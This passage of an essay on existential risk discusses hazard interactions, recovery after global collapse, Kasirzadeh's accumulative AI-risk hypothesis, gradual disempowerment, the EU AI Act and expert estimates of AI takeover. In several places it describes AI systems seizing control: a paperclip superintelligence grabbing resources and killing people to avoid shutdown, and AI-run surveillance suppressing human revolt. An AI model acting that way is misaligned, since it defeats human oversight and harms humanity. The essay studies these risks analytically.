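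Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest speaking of global catastrophic "risk" in the singular and treating each hazard as a contributor to one overall risk. That would avoid both mistakes, but it would not provide a number to replace the invented 50 per cent.

### From collapse to permanent loss

Most of the critics' evidence concerns disasters that people recovered from, but a global catastrophe is existential only if humanity never recovers. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* notes that a collapse must at least be global to qualify.

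*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) separates the steps that an argument for existential risk from AI has to establish. A failure has to start, spread widely and defeat attempts to stop it. Survivors then have to be unable to preserve or rebuild what they need for a viable future. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and the same is true of any cascade, whether or not it involves AI.

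The chance of an existential catastrophe depends heavily on the last step, whether survivors recover. Suppose that a shock has a 50 per cent chance of spreading worldwide, and that attempts to contain it then fail half the time. If survivors fail to recover 2 per cent of the time, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.5 per cent. If they fail to recover 40 per cent of the time, it is 10 per cent. Even if research on contagion greatly improved the first two estimates, the answer could still be uncertain by a factor of twenty.

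There are good reasons to think recovery would be likely. People live in many places and circumstances, so a disaster that ruins one region may spare another. Even if 99 per cent of humanity died, about 80 million people would remain, which is probably more than were alive in the early Bronze Age. Recovery also need not restore the present world. Sienicki and Sienicki note that survivors could still have a viable future with different institutions and technologies.

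Past societies have recovered from enormous losses. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. The population took well over a century to return to its earlier level, but states, churches and universities survived. Bronze Age Greece collapsed more completely. The Greeks stopped writing around 1200 BC and didn't start again for about four centuries.

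The Greeks began writing again by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, but a worldwide collapse would leave no outsiders to learn from. Past collapses were regional, so they show that people can rebuild, but not that they could do so without help from a society that had escaped.

The critics can also point to latent risks that survivors of a catastrophe would face. The industrial revolution may have depended on a reinforcing feedback in which coal and machines made it easier to obtain more energy. Survivors could not easily repeat this, because people have already burned most of the easily reached fossil fuel. They might also lack the skills to farm without modern machinery. If they lived in small, scattered groups, some groups might become too small to sustain the cooperation they need to survive. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that the minimum size for this could be much higher than the number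 needed to avoid inbreeding.

These obstacles would slow a recovery, but none clearly prevents it. Survivors would inherit far more refined metal than the first industrial societies started with, and books explaining how to generate electricity and make vaccines. Charcoal and water power could replace some of the coal. The point about small groups is more troubling. Dispersal is usually considered protective because it makes one disaster less likely to kill everyone, but it can also leave the survivors in groups too small to last alone.

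A slow recovery would also leave people exposed to other hazards for longer. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) cite a best guess of at most 0.05 per cent per century for the risk of extinction from natural hazards. At that rate, a collapse lasting 1,000 years would carry an extra extinction risk of about 0.5 per cent, and one lasting 100,000 years about 39 per cent. The case for latent risk therefore depends heavily on how long rebuilding would take. Arnscheidt and his co-authors say it is unclear whether humanity could recover from a global collapse, and they describe any reasoning about life after one as speculative.

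Cremer and Kemp think that nobody knows enough to tell which global catastrophes would be existential. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, so claims about humanity's path over centuries deserve little confidence. This is a fair warning against treating a global catastrophe as a minor setback. But the same ignorance makes it hard to show that interactions between hazards matter for existential risk. It supports keeping that possibility open and giving a wide range for the total risk.

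### Specific defences and shared ones

Cremer and Kemp also make the broadest case that lists of hazards misdirect effort. They think researchers should ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable the world is when the damage comes, instead of asking whether climate change is an existential risk. In their view, researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone tend to favour speculative dangers, because it is easier to imagine a complete story about them. Their main example was AI, though they wrote in 2021, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

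They add that writers on existential risk often treat new technologies as inevitable, and so look for defences without asking whether anyone could stop the technology. They cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it in the Vietnam War, but a 1976 convention against hostile uses seems to have curbed further research. This is a useful correction, but it is not an argument against listing hazards, because a person who puts one technology at the top of a list may want to ban it for that reason.

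Liu and colleagues raise a more practical worry. If researchers offer a neat technical fix for one hazard, politicians may adopt it and assume they have dealt with the problem, while the weaknesses that would make other hazards deadly remain.

However, many hazards need their own defences. Telescopes can find asteroids but not viruses, and vaccines do not prevent mistaken missile launches. Cremer and Kemp accept this and do not want researchers to stop studying hazards.

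Interactions can make work on a single hazard more valuable. In the invented example with a total of 2.6 per cent, eliminating one of the two hazards cuts the total to 0.1 per cent, because the pair can no longer occur together. An assessor who treated the hazards separately would expect a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, but the actual reduction is 2.5 points. The critics are right that separate assessment misjudges the total in this case, but the mistake leads people to spend too little on preventing the hazard.

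"The whole system" is also hard to act on. No institution is responsible for it, and Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that any body set up to manage its complexity would add to that complexity and might make matters worse. They propose central risk offices in governments, backups for critical infrastructure, and a search for places where a small change would have a large effect. The backups are much easier to judge than the other proposals, because someone can say what they cost and what they would do.

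The best case for the systemic view comes from concrete measures that protect against several hazards at once. Food that people can produce without sunlight, for example, would help after a supervolcano, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. An assessor who counted only its benefit after a supervolcano would undervalue it. A list of hazards can still accommodate shared defences if its users compare measures as well as dangers, adding up each measure's effect across every hazard.

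How much money should go to shared defences depends on where most of the risk lies. Food reserves and the capacity to rebuild matter a great deal if most of it lies in hazards that many people could survive, such as nuclear war, but prevention matters more if most of it lies in hazards that would defeat even a resilient society. Ord attributes more than half of the total risk to AI, and food reserves would offer little protection against a hostile system more capable than its makers. However, this reasoning assumes that AI would be a single overwhelming hazard, which Kasirzadeh disputes.

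## Accumulative AI risk: Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and its critics

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever became powerful enough to overwhelm humanity. Many smaller harms could wear down society's resilience until an event it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis and contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, in which very powerful AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. Her paper circulated as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

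### Two routes to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive route with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, which make it more capable, and then takes over factories and power grids. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing slows the process. It may kill people to stop them from switching it off.

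On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause separate problems. Trading programs unsettle markets, fake videos damage trust in the news, and automation puts people out of work. These problems make one another worse, and institutions gradually lose their ability to recover. This is the same pattern of stress and trigger described in polycrisis research, with AI adding to the stress.

On the decisive route, the disturbance comes from one superintelligence that can quickly reach almost every part of society, and the catastrophe accelerates from the start. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller, local disturbances that spread along particular links, for example from finance to employment. The catastrophe builds up slowly, with partial recoveries on the way.

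Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of AI harms to that of greenhouse gases, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. Scientists can measure the total for greenhouse gases, but fake videos and lost jobs have no common unit.

### The "perfect storm MISTER"

Kasirzadeh sets her main example, MISTER, in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

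In her story, propaganda tailored to each person has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Fake messages are so convincing that people can't tell whether a letter from a friend is real.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, democracies have adopted mass surveillance, and people who feel watched keep their dissent to themselves. AI systems profile people in discriminatory ways. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has failed, partly because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. The world economy has split into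 a US-led bloc and a China-centred one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have divided people so deeply that they struggle to restore order. AI systems in health care and communications start to fail too. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

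This is a thought experiment, and its figures for jobs and wealth are hypothetical. Kasirzadeh does not model how the harms combine or estimate the probability that they will cause a collapse, and she leaves simulations to future work.

A story with many parts is also less likely than it may seem. If five independent developments each had a 50 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 per cent. This counts against the particular story more than against the hypothesis, because harms could combine in many other ways and one harm may make another more likely.

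The cyberattack is a poor illustration of the hypothesis for another reason. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The story therefore doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed.

### Permanence and thresholds

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world economy had passed its pre-pandemic size by 2021.

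The lack of outside help could slow recovery from a worldwide collapse without preventing it. The MISTER story suggests another obstacle, which Kasirzadeh doesn't develop. In the story's 2040, AI systems handle their own maintenance, so people might no longer know how to run essential services without them. But survivors could probably relearn those skills.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a global catastrophe that may not be existential. That version is much easier to defend because it doesn't require the collapse to be permanent.

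Kasirzadeh considers a second objection, that nobody could track how so many small harms combine. She replies that the complexity makes her account more realistic than the paperclip story, and calls for monitoring warning signs and critical thresholds. But she names no thresholds, and says in a note that evaluating them is beyond her paper's scope.

Without a threshold, it is hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. A bad year looks like confirmation, but a good year is also compatible with long-term decline, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, shown as zigzags in her diagram of the accumulative route.

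Regulators could measure how quickly a system recovers. If a region took longer each year to restore electricity after storms of similar strength, that would be evidence that its power supply was becoming less resilient. Regulators would learn little from this about trust in government or the stability of banks.

### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a different slow route to existential catastrophe, in which economies and governments keep running but people lose influence over them. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, for example, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments could prosper with little regard for what people want.

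The authors compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. Sharing out the profits from AI might not solve the problem, because if most people lived on payments from the state, the state would gain power over them.

Monitoring for blackouts and market crashes could miss this danger, because the economy might be growing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

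The gradual disempowerment scenario also better explains why the harm would be permanent. A lasting collapse of the power supply would shut down many of the AI systems that had caused the trouble, and survivors could rebuild without them. In gradual disempowerment, the AI systems keep running, and automated surveillance and security forces could prevent a revolt.

The argument is weakest about the early stages, when people could still refuse to hand over so much power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push them to hand it over anyway, since companies and countries that held back would lose out to those that did not. Their argument therefore depends on governments failing to agree on limits that apply to everyone.

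### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" in yet another sense. *Article 51* applies it to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products and services that use the models.

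The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also decide that a model below this threshold qualifies. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

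This legal category is closer to the decisive hypothesis than to the accumulative one, because it singles out the most capable models. Many of the systems in the MISTER story, such as smart fridges and trading programs, would probably fall outside it. Other parts of the Act cover some ordinary uses of AI, including hiring and critical infrastructure, but they treat each use separately.

The EU's code of practice for these models names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Chin 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). This list closely resembles Ord's list of hazards, although the code also covers whether a risk could compound or cascade. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal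 category.

### Resistance and conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment contain only reinforcing feedback and show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters in the 1830s destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička adds that countries will respond differently. The EU's stronger protections for workers, for example, may help it absorb job losses, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

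People also react to what they expect AI to do. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by the expected arrival of extremely powerful AI. The upheaval could redirect or even stop AI development before such systems exist.

His claim that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh mentions stabilising feedback in a note, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance, though their resistance leads governments to increase it. A fairer criticism is that she doesn't explain why resistance in her scenario always fails.

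Resistance does not guarantee safety either. The Luddites and the machine-breakers of the 1830s had little lasting effect, and Jedlička concedes that the authorities may suppress a revolt. He also accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. A violent conflict over AI could even trigger a collapse. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that the overall danger is smaller.

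### What happens if AI stops improving

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk matters for estimates of humanity's chances of surviving AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
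- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

In their model, humanity survives if any one of these happens. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that a technical plateau would not protect people from accumulative risk. Companies and governments could keep installing existing AI in banks, armies and public services, and together these systems could make society fragile.

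Cappelen and his co-authors could reply by appealing to their definition of "extremely powerful" AI, which is AI with the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. If ordinary systems could together pose that threat, AI might already count as extremely powerful. But then a future plateau in AI progress would be much less reassuring, because it would come too late to help.

Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would give enough warning of accumulative risk. A society can seem sound even as it becomes more fragile, as the banking system did before 2008. She recommends something like the stress tests central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A government could ask, for example, how many days its hospitals could operate without grid electricity or internet access.

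Accumulative risk is also hard to regulate one product at a time. Suppose each of 1,000 uses of AI independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator might reasonably approve each one, yet together they would carry a risk of about 9.5 per cent. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, which advises against policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm, does not specify whether regulators should judge each decision alone or all of them together.

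### The case for putting takeover first

Some leading researchers think an AI takeover is the most urgent danger. One of them is Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI with human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years.

He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. In *Driverless*, the journalist Paul Wells (2026) reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

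If he is even roughly right, a takeover could happen long before accumulated harms caused a collapse. It is also easier to see why a takeover would be permanent, since AI systems that had defeated humanity could stop people from regaining control. With slow harms, people at least have time to notice and respond.

Christiano's figures are one expert's judgement, but Kasirzadeh gives no estimate for accumulative risk. Without one, it is hard to justify her view that researchers should give the two routes equal attention, though the risk may not be negligible.

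The two dangers may be connected. Christiano told Patel that AI companies' security is too weak and that their risk assessment and governance may be too immature to detect serious problems in time. Accumulated harms that weakened institutions further would make a takeover more likely. Such harms would be what Ord calls a risk factor, so people who worry mainly about takeover would also have reason to reduce them.

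### Evidence from 2026

In autumn 2026, some events resembled parts of the MISTER story. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and the agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (Newsweek, December 2026) reported that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

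The Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. This risk differs from the one in Kasirzadeh's story, where AI-driven manipulation and trading destabilise markets, because loans for data centres could go unpaid even if every AI system worked as intended.

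These reports show that disturbances are growing, but they contain little information about resilience. To judge resilience, people would need to know how many targets kept working during attacks, how quickly the others recovered, and whether recovery was getting slower. Frequent attacks might even lead organisations to improve their defences. Resilience is easiest to measure in finance, because central banks already have stress tests.

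There was also public resistance of the kind Jedlička describes. On 3 November, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, November 2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). Florida had already sued in June.

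The votes and lawsuits are stabilising feedbacks, but nobody knows whether they are strong enough to matter. Opponents of data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes may move construction elsewhere without changing how people use AI. The lawsuits may lead OpenAI to make its products safer, but that depends partly on the courts.

Resistance can also relieve pressure on one system while increasing it on another. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, one of investors' worries was that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026). Limits on construction may protect a town's water supply but make it harder for AI companies to repay their debts.

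### Central oversight and distributed monitoring

For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, including international monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, so they can see when problems in several sectors are building up together.

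Central oversight has a clearer target because few companies can train the most advanced models, and regulators can set rules based on the amount of computation used to train them, as the EU does. Enforcing such rules worldwide would still require governments to cooperate.

The monitoring network could begin with existing regulators. An energy regulator might find that hospitals have enough backup power for three days, while a telecoms regulator finds that phone networks would fail after one. By combining these findings, the regulators would learn that hospitals would have electricity but no phones for two days of a long blackout. Someone would then need the authority to order better backups, and Kasirzadeh does not say who should have it.
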